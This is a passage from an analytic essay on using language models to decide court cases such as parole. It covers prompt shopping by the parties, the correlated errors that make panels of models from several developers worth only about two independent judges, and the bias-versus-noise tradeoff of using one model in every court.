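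Whoever writes the prompt can also influence the verdict. In the parole example, the prisoner would have a 10% chance of parole if the prosecution chose wording C and a 90% chance if the defence chose wording A. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which an interested party varies the prompt until the model gives the answer they want. With GPT-4, each verdict came from at least one of their nine questions in 133 of the 138 cases, so both the insurer and the policyholder could nearly always have found a question that favoured them.

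Four of the nine versions of the question, three of which used "disagree" or "not covered", caused two-thirds of the departures from the majority verdict. The other side might object to such odd phrasing. But even without those four versions, the verdicts were unanimous in only 33% of the combinations. So a lawyer could often have got the opposite answer with an ordinary-looking question, at least from the weaker models that dominate the experiment.

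Arbel and Hoffman propose that each side disclose its prompt and let the other side run a prompt of its own, which would expose some of this. A court could go further and write several versions of its standard question before it sees any cases, run all of them, and report each result. If the verdict depended on the version, as in the parole example, the court would know not to rely on the model in that case. This would not stop prompt shopping altogether, because someone still has to describe the facts, and a party can choose its words there too.

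### When several models make the same mistake

Asking several models and following the majority avoids depending on one of them. But if the models make the same mistakes, a large panel adds little. Suppose that *n* judges, human or machine, each have errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is:

σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

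Adding more judges shrinks only the second term. If their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), the variance of their average is σ²/*n*, the same as for repeated independent runs. If *r* = 1, a hundred judges are no better than one. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula gives σ² × (0.39 + 0.61/9), or 0.458σ², so the nine models were equivalent to 1/0.458, or about 2.2, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would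 be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel of nine was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. In two further tests, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

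People also share mistakes, as Goldberg's psychologists probably did. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. But the comparison favors people because the majority's answer counts as correct, so mistakes that most of them make are missed.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better:

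| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompt styles | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models from Google | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last three models come from different companies, yet two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated. At 92% accuracy, this means that when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. Buying models from several companies therefore does not ensure independent verdicts.

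Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make several good models look wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately reversing up to 10% of the key's answers hardly changed their estimate, but the check they report used the small models. For a model with 92% accuracy, a few mistakes in the key would make up a larger share of the apparent errors.

Models of quite different designs also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used Jev, the model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text, to mark essays, conversations and other texts. The study compared 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes with the answers of three ordinary language models. Those models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies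 gave the same wrong answer in 94.8% of cases. The human markers had disagreed on many of these items, so some of the supposed errors may be defensible opinions.

A court should therefore not treat agreement between two companies' models as strong confirmation. If a trial court relied on one model and the appeal court checked its decision with another, the second model would often repeat the first one's mistakes.

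### One model in every court

If every court used the same version of one model, the same prompt, and software that always gives the same output for the same input, there would be no system noise. But every court would also repeat the model's mistakes.

Suppose 100 courts each hear one case of the same unusual kind, and each court's judge has an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong. About 10 of the 100 people would get a wrong decision. If every court used the same model instead, either all 100 decisions would be wrong or none would, depending on whether the model handles that kind of case correctly. If the model gets 10% of all kinds of case wrong, its overall error rate is the same as the judges', but its errors all fall on the same sorts of people. Someone it wrongly refuses would get the same result in any other court that used it.

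Accepting some bias to remove noise can still be worthwhile. In the 1981 audit of federal judges, sentences in a typical case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Even if those judges had been right on average, their mean squared error would have been 3.4², or about 11.6. A model that made every sentence two years too long would have a mean squared error of only 4, although every defendant would serve too much time.

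Defenders of a single model can reply that such a uniform error is easier to find and correct than hundreds of different ones. Once someone measures the two-year excess, one change to the system removes it for everybody. To correct human judges, a court system would have to measure each judge's error separately and persuade each one to change.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* offers some support for this reply. On average, Jev and the three language models gave lower marks than people in six of seven sets of texts. The researchers could easily measure a gap like this on a sample of texts that people have marked, then adjust the models' marks to allow for it. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using about 100 trusted answers to estimate how accurate the models are and which mistakes they share.

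Errors that depend on the details of a case are harder to correct. More sophisticated ways of combining the nine models' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and an equally skilled independent one, even when the method could use the correct answers. Monitoring agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking them against trusted answers. In one experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 as the majority's decisions became less reliable, which made the panel seem more independent.

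Trusted answers are especially scarce in bail and parole, where nobody learns how a person who stays locked up would have behaved. Researchers could no longer compare lenient judges with strict ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, if one model made every decision. If that model always refused to release a certain kind of prisoner, the records would never show whether those prisoners were safe to release.
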